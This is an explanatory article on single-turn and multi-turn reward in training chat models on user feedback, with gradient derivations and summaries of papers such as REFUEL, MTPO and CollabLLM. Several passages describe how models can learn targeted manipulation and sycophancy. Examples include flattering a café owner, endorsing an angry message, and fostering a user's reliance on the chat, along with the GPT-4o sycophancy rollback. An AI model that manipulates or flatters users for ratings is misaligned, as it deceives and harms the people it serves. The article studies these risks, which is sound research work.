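# Single-turn and multi-turn reward in training language models on user feedback

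## Turns, rewards and sources of feedback

Single-turn and multi-turn training are two ways of using rewards to improve a chat model, a language model that holds conversations with people. A turn is a user message and the model's reply to it, and a reward is a number that measures how good a reply was. In single-turn training, a reply gets credit only for its own reward, while in multi-turn training it also gets credit for later rewards in the same conversation. What the reply leads the user to say and feel afterwards can therefore raise or lower its credit.

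The choice between single-turn and multi-turn reward matters especially when the rewards come from users. Users press thumbs-up buttons, complain, say thank you or leave, and developers can turn any of these reactions into a training signal. A model rewarded for users' later reactions may learn to plan ahead, for instance by asking a question now so that it can give better advice two messages later. It may also learn to change a user's mood or opinions because doing so leads to good ratings.

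### How feedback changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, a stage called pre-training. A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer the user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pre-trained Llama model that received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009. The steps that turn such a model into an assistant are together called post-training.

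OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Developers first have the model imitate good answers. Then they give it a prompt, have it write several responses, rate each one, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

A woman whose sister forgot her birthday pastes an angry text message into a chat window and asks whether she should send it. The model samples two replies. One says the message is honest and she should send it. The other says the middle sentence reads as an accusation, and asks whether she wants an apology or wants to see her sister. Researchers call the model in training a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. This policy might produce the first reply seven times in ten and the second three times in ten, and training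 on ratings changes those proportions.

Paying a person to rate every sample would be slow and expensive because training uses so many. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a second model to predict the ratings. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on roughly 10,000 example answers, used people's comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts to train the predictor, and then trained the policy against the predictor on about 31,000 prompts.

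The predictor is the reward model. In the birthday case, annotators (paid raters) read both replies and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, then learns to score the picked reply above the other. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. In the usual formula, equal scores mean that a judge is equally likely to prefer either reply, a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. Lambert notes that the picked reply need not be correct or even good, since annotators only compare it with the other reply.

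The adjustment follows the policy gradient. For each sampled reply, the training program works out which small changes to the model's internal numbers would make that reply more probable, then multiplies those changes by a measure of how good the reply was. Replies with a positive measure become more probable, and those with a negative one less so. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the same calculation as in training by imitation, except that the reward weights each response. Developers commonly subtract an average first, such as the mean reward of the other replies sampled for the same prompt, so that a reply is reinforced only if it scores above that average. They often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates human judgement and optimising hard against it can raise the reward without improving the replies.

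The model need not intend any of this. If it scores well for approving angry messages, training makes it approve them more often, whatever the reason for the score.

Standard RLHF is single-turn training. Lambert describes an episode as one prompt, drawn from a fixed dataset, and one reply, which has no effect on which prompt comes next. This holds even when the data contain long conversations. A developer can use a conversation up to and including the user's fourth message as the prompt, sample new replies and score them, without ever learning how the user would have answered. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between static and interactive tests of chat models. In a static test, the model's reply does not influence what the user asks next. MT-Bench, a well-known test of 80 two-turn dialogues, is largely static. In an interactive task, the reply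 changes the next message, and its quality includes how it shapes the turns after it.

### Who judges, when, and how far back credit goes

A developer who wants to train on the birthday conversation has to choose who judges the replies, when they judge them, and how many turns' rewards count towards each reply's credit. This number of turns is called the horizon. Each choice can change without affecting the other two, so annotators can rate whole conversations and users can rate single replies.

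In single-turn training, someone judges a reply as soon as they have read it, and the reply gets credit for that judgement alone. Training can be single-turn whoever the judge is, though different judges may reward the same reply in opposite ways. An annotator working from written guidelines marks the approving reply down because it passed over the accusation, but the woman gives it a thumbs-up because she feels that someone is on her side. A developer could also use a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user, and its judgement would depend on how the developer had described the woman. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mostly used a small Llama model for this role in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

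The timing of the judgement can also vary while the woman remains the judge and the horizon stays at one reply. She can press a button as soon as she reads the reply. The developer can instead compute a score from her next message, which is called a next-message reward. "Perfect, sending it now" would count as praise, but such messages can be ambiguous. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a message from a real chat log, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which the annotators counted as both praise and complaint. Or the app can ask her at the end of the conversation, after her sister has written back in a fury, how useful the opening reply was. Each of these scores applies only to that reply, so the horizon is still one, but a later score can reflect more of what happened afterwards. The final rating reflects the quarrel, which had not yet happened when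 she could first press the button. A horizon of one therefore keeps later events out of the reward only if the judgement also comes early.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists several signals that come from users: thumbs ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the follow-up message, and whether the user returns the next day. A developer could attach any of these to a single reply, even the ones that arrive later.

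For the horizon, let the woman press a button after each of three replies, and count a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no click as 0. These are invented scores for the two ways the conversation might go:

| Opening reply | Click on reply 1 | Click on reply 2 | Click on reply 3 | Credit to reply 1, horizon of one | Credit to reply 1, horizon of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the message | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
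| Asks what she wants | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The same judge makes the same clicks at the same moments in both calculations. Training favours approval when the horizon is one but favours the question when it is three, because the opening reply then gets credit for the later rewards too. The sum of the rewards within the horizon is called the return. An annotator who read the finished transcript and scored each reply could supply the rewards for the same sum.

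In a real conversation, the woman either sends the message or doesn't, so nobody can observe both rows of the table. A developer can restart a simulator from the same point as often as they like, which is one attraction of training against simulated users when the horizon is long.

### Why developers want feedback from users

Lambert estimates that collecting preference data from annotators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and treats a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks, as a small one. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes, because training works best on judgements of replies from the current model or a closely related one. Users of a deployed chat model judge its current replies every day for free, so Williams and colleagues see their feedback as a route to continuous training without manual labelling.

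Users rarely rate a chatbot's responses, but they often send follow-up messages, which can also serve as feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on a nine-week study of Cider Chat, a coding assistant for developers at Google. Users clicked a thumb on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, while about 67 per cent of conversations contained at least one follow-up message from which the researchers could try to infer the user's satisfaction. Han and colleagues found a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on only about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. A popular service can still collect many ratings at such rates. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on 42,857 rated samples from Anthropic's Claude for October 2024 alone, of which 76 per cent were positive. However, users choose whether to rate, so the conversations they rate may differ from the rest.

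Users also know things that annotators don't. An annotator has never met the sister and won't learn how the message was received. Han and colleagues argue that annotators following guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities, so they trained a reward model on Love reactions to optimise for those users more directly. Training a Llama model partly on the reward model's scores raised the rate of Love reactions by up to 28 per cent in a live test. It also made the tone bubblier, and when they optimised too strongly for Love reactions, the model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

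Developers also have a commercial motive. In the Meta data, users whose Love rate was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation does not show that more Love reactions make people stay, but it explains why the signal appeals to a company that wants to keep its users. Williams and colleagues cite personalisation as another attraction, because a model trained on each user's reactions can fit its language and content to that user.

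In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or of their interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal was one of several changes that may have caused this in combination, so the episode doesn't show how much harm user feedback does by itself.

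### Why users are easier to target than annotators

In the standard arrangement, the prompt comes from a dataset and the reply goes into a queue for an annotator to rate. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy cannot learn to exploit one annotator's quirks, because nothing in the prompt reveals who the annotator will be. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators on average. Annotators have limited time and cannot check everything, so a confident wrong answer may get past most of them. But such a trick has to work across the whole pool, and it shows up in the model's behaviour towards everybody.

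With user feedback, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. The birthday message shows that its author is hurt and would like support, and if the app stores earlier conversations, the policy may also have weeks of her history as input. Training makes a reply more likely in contexts like the one where it was rewarded. A policy can therefore learn to endorse angry messages from people who write as she does, while staying frank with people who would give flattery a low rating. This selective treatment is called targeted manipulation when it works through harmful influence.

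Honest personalisation uses the same information. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) adds a description of the user, based on their long-term history, to the prompt during training, so that the model learns to connect that history with what the user prefers at each turn. A tutor needs this information to remember a pupil's weak spots. Withholding it would protect users but remove much of what makes their feedback useful.

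The distinction between the two kinds of judge is less clear when annotators chat with the model themselves. In an early interface that Anthropic built for training Claude, a rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies at each step. Williams and colleagues count this as the main exception to their argument, since the policy can make use of the rater's own messages. Lambert relays a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the roles would make it difficult to hold a conversation in real time, because the person writing the prompts would have to wait for someone else's verdict after every reply.

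Suppose, finally, that the policy tries a third opening, telling the woman that her sister has never valued her and that she can always talk things over in the chat instead. She presses thumbs-up, comes to rely on the chat, and presses it twice more. With a horizon of three, the opening gets credit for all three clicks, including those it earned by changing how she feels about her sister. With a horizon of one, it gets credit only for the immediate click. Does limiting credit to one reply stop a model from learning to manipulate users?

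## What single-turn training leaves out of the gradient

Whether single-turn training protects users depends partly on what it leaves out of the gradient used to update the model. This gradient is short enough to write out, first for a single reply and then for a whole conversation.

### The gradient for one reply

Let x be the conversation so far, ending with a user message, and let y be the model's reply. The developer draws x from a fixed dataset D, the policy gives the reply a probability π(y | x), and the judge gives it a reward r(x, y). The Greek letter θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Single-turn training tries to make the average reward as large as possible:

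$$J_1(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers maximised this average minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They also continued training some of their models on pre-training text, but neither this nor the penalty adds later turns to the objective.

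The gradient, written ∇, lists how much the average would rise for a small increase in each parameter. The parameters enter the formula in one place only, the policy's probabilities:

$$\nabla J_1=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

No computer can add up every possible reply. But calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and putting this into the formula turns the sum into an average over replies that the policy actually samples:

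$$\nabla J_1=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

E means "the average of". The factor ∇log π, which statisticians call the score function, is the direction that makes the sampled reply more probable. The formula is therefore the policy gradient described earlier, with the reward as the multiplier.

### The gradient for a conversation

In a conversation of T turns, the user answers each reply. Call the history at turn t x<sub>t</sub>, the reply y<sub>t</sub> and its reward r<sub>t</sub>. The user then writes a message u<sub>t+1</sub> with probability P(u<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), and the next history is the old one with the reply and the new message added. Multi-turn training tries to maximise the average return:

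$$J_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\,]$$

The multi-turn objective looks like T copies of the single-turn objective, except that every history after the opening message depends on what the model said earlier.

A whole conversation has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$p_\theta = D(x_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)\;P(u_2\mid x_1,y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x_2)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x_T)$$

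The same step as before gives ∇J<sub>T</sub> as the average of the return multiplied by ∇log p. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ∇log p splits into one piece for each factor. As OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, points out, the pieces that belong to the environment are zero, because the environment does not contain the model's parameters. In a chat, the environment is the dataset of opening messages and the user. Only the policy's own pieces remain. Writing g<sub>t</sub> for ∇log π(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>):

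$$\nabla J_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,(r_1+\dots+r_T)\Big]$$

As it stands, the third reply gets credit for the first reward, which it cannot have affected. These contributions cancel on average. Once the history is fixed, the earlier reward is a constant, and the average of g<sub>t</sub> over all possible replies is the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1 and so never changes. Earlier rewards therefore add noise to the estimate and nothing else, and OpenAI drops them. (The same cancellation is why developers may subtract an average reward without biasing the result.) What is left divides into two sums:

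$$\nabla J_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,r_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} g_t\,(r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T)\Big]$$

Single-turn training has only terms of the form g<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>, which multiply each reply's gradient by that reply's own reward. It omits the terms that multiply a reply's gradient by the reward from a later turn, which in a three-turn conversation are g<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>, g<sub>1</sub>r<sub>3</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>r<sub>3</sub>. If the judge scores each reply as soon as it appears, the user's later behaviour can make an earlier reply more or less probable only through these omitted terms.

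### Neither method differentiates through the user

Multi-turn training includes the missing terms without modeling the user. The user's probabilities P drop out of the derivation, so the developer never needs to know them, and training never calculates how a small change in the reply would alter the user's mood.

Changing the model changes what users write. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the gradient can still be written without a term for the policy's effect on which situations come up. Their formula multiplies the change in each action's probability by the action's long-run value, which is the average total reward that follows when the policy takes the action and then carries on as usual. This value already accounts for everything the user does in response. It is normally unknown,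 but a program can estimate it by letting the conversation run and adding up the rewards.

In practice, multi-turn training samples what the user does next and weights the reply by the result. Stanford's course notes *2. Policy Gradients* advise against applying automatic differentiation to a sampled run as if its actions and rewards were differentiable through the environment. They recommend multiplying the log-probability of each action by a weight instead. The weight is a number, so a single-turn program can use the same code with a different number. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They proved that an ordinary single-turn optimiser improves a model over whole conversations if its reward model predicts the total reward still to come rather than the quality of the current reply. They also note that most widely used RLHF software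 still aims at single-turn objectives.

A developer who wants to prevent manipulation therefore has no gradient path through the user to block. Even if the user is a simulator and the developer has all its parameters, the training program treats it as a black box that returns text. The model learns to influence the user because some replies happened to precede better rewards.

### Flattery, frankness and a useful question

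Suppose a man shows a chat model his plan for a café, and the model can give one of two replies. The frank reply, which tells him that the rent would use up the profit, scores 0.7, and the next turn scores 0.6. The flattering reply scores only 0.6 because he half suspects it is flattery, but it puts him in a good mood, and the next turn scores 0.9. (The scores are invented.) Let p be the probability that the model flatters him, and assume that its behaviour on the second turn stays fixed.

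With a horizon of one, the expected reward is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.6p, or 0.7 − 0.1p, where p is the probability of flattery. The derivative with respect to p is −0.1, so training makes flattery rarer. With a horizon of two, frankness has a return of 1.3 and flattery has a return of 1.5. The expected return is 1.3 + 0.2p, and its derivative is +0.2, so training makes flattery more common. The derivatives differ by 0.3 because single-turn training omits the later reward, which is 0.3 higher after flattery.

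The sampled version gives the same answer without any knowledge of the man. At p = 0.5, the direction factor, measured along p, is 2 for a flattering reply and −2 for a frank one. If the program samples one of each and weights them by their returns, it gets (2 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.3) / 2 = 0.2. Weighting them by their immediate rewards instead gives −0.1.

Single-turn training gives a good result here only because the man scored frankness higher right away. If he had given flattery 0.8 at that point, training with a horizon of one would have reinforced flattery instead.

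If we swap the later scores and make the frank reply a question about whether he has had a quote for the rent, that reply scores 0.7 now and 0.9 next turn, when his answer allows better advice. Flattery scores 0.6 both times. The two-turn derivative is −0.4, while the single-turn derivative is still −0.1. Both methods discourage flattery, but single-turn training counts only a quarter of the question's two-turn advantage over flattery.

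A question also often gets a lower immediate score than a confident guess, as it did in the birthday conversation. Suppose the guess scores 0.7 now and 0.6 later, and the question scores 0.6 now and 0.9 later. These are the same scores as for frankness and flattery in the original example, so the derivatives are the same too, and single-turn training suppresses the question while two-turn training teaches it. The gradient is the same whether the user is happier because he got better advice or because the model flattered him.

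Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, show GPT-4 and Gemini each answering a query about "football" as if the word had only one meaning. They suspect this happens because annotators rank the next reply without seeing where it leads, and so may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question that has not yet led to an answer. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make the same argument about raters in general, who cannot know whether asking was better than answering until they see how the user responds. They also give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake by itself but may be a sound start to a negotiation.

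Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy that credits a clarifying question for the answer the model gives after the user replies. Human annotators had recorded several answers to each ambiguous query, and simulated users, each wanting a different one, supplied the clarifications. The researchers preferred the opening reply that led the most users to the answer they wanted, and broke ties in favour of answering directly so that models would not learn to ask unnecessary questions. Across three base models, training on these labels improved F1, which combines how many of the wanted answers a model gives with how many of its answers are right, by 4 to 5 per cent over training on single-turn labels. The reward came from matching short factual answers known in advance, so a model could not raise it by pleasing the user. The result therefore supports the case for foresight but is not evidence about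 flattery.

The gradient terms for later rewards do not always push a model towards harm. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) used simulated five-turn conversations in which one language model played the user and rated each reply, and another judged at the end whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Optimising only the individual replies could make the conversation worse, because some replies that were acceptable on their own led to harm over the five turns. Using the final judgement to choose how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness for each type of user gave better results. A Llama model made that judgement, not a person, so the experiment shows that optimising for individual replies can be more harmful than optimising for the whole conversation, but not how often this happens with real users.

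### What happens to the earlier turns

Single-turn methods can train on long conversations by treating everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and optimising only that reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues note in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) that the paper introducing direct preference optimisation (DPO) handled Anthropic's multi-turn dialogues this way. DPO is a popular method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

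A problem with one prompt and one reply is formally called a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A gambler sees some information (the context), pulls one of several levers and collects the payout, and the pull has no effect on what the next gambler finds. The InstructGPT paper calls its training set-up a "bandit environment". The bandit formulation leaves out that, in a conversation, the model's earlier replies help determine the context for its later ones.

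Besides leaving out credit for later turns, single-turn training uses conversation histories in which some other model, often an older one, wrote the replies. Once the trained model is in use, it writes the earlier replies itself, and users respond to those. If the old model was dry and careful, the dataset will contain few conversations in which the model has just praised the user three times in a row. A new model that praises freely will produce many such conversations, despite having had little training on them. Statisticians call this difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use covariate shift.

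Gao and colleagues' comparisons help separate the effect of mismatched histories from that of missing credit. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model simulating the user and a reward model as the judge. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the untrained model's on 500 test dialogues. In the standard single-turn version, the earlier turns came from the dataset and the model learned only from its last reply. A second version changed only the histories, by having the model write its own earlier replies, and still trained it only on the last. A third kept the dataset's histories but let the model learn from replies at any turn, with credit based on how the conversation ended. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over the five turns, for three algorithms that turn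 rewards into updates.

| Algorithm | Dataset histories, last reply only | Own histories, last reply only | Dataset histories, credit for later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 44.3 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| DPO | 51.6 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| REBEL | 51.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

Either change helped with all three algorithms, so the standard version seems to have two separate faults. REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' own algorithm, fixes both and did better on average than any entry in the table. They also claim that training on the model's own histories beat every method that used the dataset's. That is true for DPO, a tie for REBEL and false for RLOO. Most of the differences are small, and with 500 dialogues the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about two percentage points. The pattern is believable because it appears with all three algorithms.

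A second experiment replaced the simulated user with questions from recorded dialogues, which stayed the same whatever the model said. An early reply could still affect the final score through the model's own later replies, but it could no longer affect what the user asked. Using the model's own histories again helped, by 3 points on one dataset and about half a point on the other. Adding credit for later turns while keeping the dataset's histories gave mixed results on Anthropic's dialogues and sharply lowered win rates on the other dataset, from 67 to 33 per cent for RLOO and from 70 to 34 per cent for REBEL. Extending the horizon does not reliably improve a model if the rest of the training set-up stays the same.

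The mismatch can also grow as an interaction goes on. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained a student model to imitate an expert model, ran both on long tasks, and measured how far apart their histories were at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until about turn 30, and then kept rising, even though the student had learned from the expert's runs. The agents took dozens of steps, so the finding applies more to long sessions than to a five-turn chat.

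Training on conversation histories the model itself produced, as also happens when a developer retrains on new conversations, does not restore the missing terms. Suppose the café model has flattered its user, who is now in a good mood, and training includes the conversation that followed. The program samples a second reply, computes a reward of 0.9 for it and reinforces it. This trains the model to talk to people it has flattered, but the flattering reply gets no credit for the 0.9 reward.

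## How multi-turn training credits a reply for later turns

A developer needs two things to credit a reply for later turns, a reward that covers those turns and a way to work out how much each reply contributed to it. A score for the whole conversation provides only the reward. If a user leaves happy after five replies, the score doesn't show whether the assistant's opening question or its final answer made the difference.

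### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues had the judge evaluate only completed conversations. Their training program samples two conversations with the same opening, and a preference model estimates how likely the judge is to prefer one to the other.

An ordinary reward model scores each conversation separately, which always produces a ranking, but real preferences may not form one. A judge might prefer a lively lesson to a thorough one, a thorough lesson to a short one, and a short lesson to a lively one. No set of scores can represent this cycle, but a preference model can, because it compares conversations in pairs. There may then be no best way to teach, so Shani and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Their procedure, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), approaches the equilibrium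 through self-play. It compares conversations that the current model has just produced and uses a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They proved that MTPO converges to the equilibrium for an idealised model that stores a separate probability for every reply in every situation.

The comparison comes after the last turn, and a value function carries it back to the earlier ones. Let Q(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>) be the average probability that the finished conversation wins its comparison if the model gives reply y<sub>t</sub> after history x<sub>t</sub> and then carries on as usual. Let V(x<sub>t</sub>) be the same average before the model has chosen its reply. (Both also subtract the penalty for drifting.) The credit for the reply is the difference, known as the advantage:

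$$A(x_t,y_t)=Q(x_t,y_t)-V(x_t)$$

Suppose lessons that reach a certain point win 50 per cent of their comparisons on average, but 60 per cent if the teacher next asks how the student likes to learn. The question's advantage is 0.1, although the student has learned nothing from it yet. Nobody knows these averages in practice, so a second network learns to predict the average, V, from the conversation so far, and the program estimates each advantage from those predictions and the final result.

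The main test was Education Dialogue, a set of lessons written by Google's Gemini. A teacher has to explain a topic such as the periodic table without knowing which teaching method, such as discussion, works best for the student. Shani and colleagues fine-tuned small T5 language models to play both parts. Gemini also acted as the judge, using a description of good teaching that included clear explanations and room for questions. For the single-turn baseline, the judge compared two candidate replies at one point in a lesson and was told to consider their effect on the rest of it.

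Lessons from the better of two MTPO variants beat those from single-turn RLHF about 95 per cent of the time with models of 3 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the time with models of 770 million. The researchers also built a multi-turn version of RLHF, which keeps the feedback on whole conversations but uses an ordinary reward model. It beat single-turn RLHF 82 per cent of the time with the larger models and 55 per cent with the smaller ones. Much of MTPO's lead in the smaller models therefore seems to come from comparing conversations directly, and not from the longer horizon alone.

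Another baseline labelled single replies by how the conversation turned out. The program continued the lesson from both candidate replies, and the judge compared the endings. RLHF on these labels did no better than RLHF on ordinary single-turn labels, winning 48.5 per cent of the comparisons between the two. Shani and colleagues suspect that such labels mislead once training has changed how the model would continue the conversation, which would mean that looking ahead only once, before training starts, isn't enough.

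A second test, Car Dealer, used the sale price as the reward. The dealer trained with MTPO learned only from comparisons between conversations, but reached about the same price (58.6 in the test's units) as a dealer trained on the price itself (58.4). A multi-turn method raises whatever the later reward measures, even if the user has a different aim, as the customer does here in wanting to pay less.

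Language models played every part in these tests, including the judge's, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

### Two futures from one history

A value function takes up memory, because the second network may be as large as the policy. REFUEL, the algorithm by Gao and colleagues, does without one. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
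2. The model writes two alternative replies at that turn, and both conversations run on to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two finished conversations.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that the shift in its odds between the two replies matches the difference between the scores.

Up to the chosen turn the two conversations are identical. The difference between their scores is therefore, on average, the difference in long-run value between the two replies. Write x for the shared history, y and y′ for the replies, and R and R′ for the scores. The last step fits a new policy to this target:

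$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right]\approx R-R'$$

The number η sets how far one round can move the policy. The program minimises the squared difference between the two sides over all collected pairs. This is a regression, like fitting a line to points.

Suppose the café model has only two possible replies, asking about the rent or guessing it, and is equally likely to give either. The conversation that opened with the question scores 0.9 and the one that opened with the guess scores 0.5. With η = 1, the new policy should make the question e<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.5, times as likely as the guess, so the question's probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A single pair can be misleading, since the man may have been more forthcoming in the first conversation. A least-squares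 fit over many pairs gives the average difference.

After two rounds, the REFUEL model won 56.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model, averaged over five turns. The best of the alternatives from the previous section won 54.2 per cent. On the first turn, REFUEL won 55 per cent, while the standard version of REBEL, a single-turn method trained on recorded histories, won 60 per cent. On the fifth turn, REFUEL won 59 per cent and REBEL won 48 per cent. This pattern would be expected if REFUEL's training made the opening reply slightly worse in order to improve later ones, but with 500 test dialogues, only the gap on the fifth turn is clearly larger than chance would explain.

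The same 8-billion-parameter model also overtook a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the fourth and fifth turns. The larger model was far ahead on the first turn, with 70 per cent, and had the higher average. REFUEL still came first when recorded questions replaced the simulated user. It scored 83 per cent on Anthropic's dialogues, against 80 for the next best method, and 80 per cent on the other dataset, against 73.

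### Simulating the next few turns

REFUEL runs every conversation to its end. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates only the next few turns and uses the outcome as the reward for the current reply. A prompted GPT-4o mini plays the user and has access to the user's goal, which the assistant has to find out.

For each candidate reply, the program samples several ways the conversation might continue and averages their scores:

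$$\mathrm{MR}(y_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R_{\text{task}}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+R_{\text{judge}}\,\big]$$

Here R<sub>task</sub> measures success at the task, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty of up to one point for length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). R<sub>judge</sub> is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. A window w limits how many further turns the program simulates. The reward covers only the current reply when w = 0 and two more turns when w = 2, which makes the horizon three turns.

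Once every candidate reply has a reward, the rest of the training can be single-turn. The program either pairs high-reward replies with low-reward ones and trains on the pairs with DPO, or uses the rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues describe a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the model supplies code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. In the other, the model asks which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge that rates immediate helpfulness favours the first reply. A score based only on the task gives both replies zero, because the code in the first is wrong and the second contains no code. When the program simulates two or three more turns, the second reply scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to a correct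 function.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three tasks with simulated users. The table compares the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and a version trained with DPO on its own fresh replies. BLEU measures how closely the final document matches a target article.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
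| Editing documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Thousand tokens per conversation | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Writing code | Tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Thousand tokens per conversation | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| | Thousand tokens per conversation | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5 per cent average improvement in task performance over the instructed model. The absolute gains are between about two and four points. They also report a 46 per cent rise in interactivity, as rated by a language-model judge. This is less surprising, because the training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity.

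A further experiment on document editing isolates the effect of the horizon, which the comparisons in the table don't do because neither baseline was trained on the task. The researchers compared windows of one, two and three turns with three rewards for the immediate reply, one of which used the same formula with w = 0. All three windows gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than the immediate rewards. Longer windows generally did better, and the researchers recommend two turns as a compromise between quality and cost.

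### Training on complete simulated conversations

Several papers from 2026 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs neither a value function nor paired replies. GRPO runs a group of conversations from the same opening, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes every reply in a conversation more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative.

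*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) applied this to open-ended chats of up to five turns. Two language models, given the simulated user's goal, scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10.

In May, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, also gave a single reward after the last turn, but based it only on the quality of the final document or the correctness of the final answer. They also worked out how much a mismatch in conversation histories can cost. Let ε<sub>i</sub> measure how far the trained policy departs, at turn i, from the policy that wrote the training conversations. Over H turns, counted from zero, the expected returns of the two policies differ by at most

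$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward for a turn. A departure on the first turn counts H times because it can alter every history that follows. If the departures are equally large on every turn, the sum is 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the length. This is a ceiling on the damage and not a forecast of it. The same formula holds when ε measures how far a simulated user departs from a real one. Training on live simulated conversations thus removes one mismatch and introduces another.

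The experiment shows both effects. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained either on recorded histories or in live conversations with a simulated user. The simulator was either a prompted language model or a "calibrated" one, which had been trained further on example conversations.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 | 85.0 |
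| Live, prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
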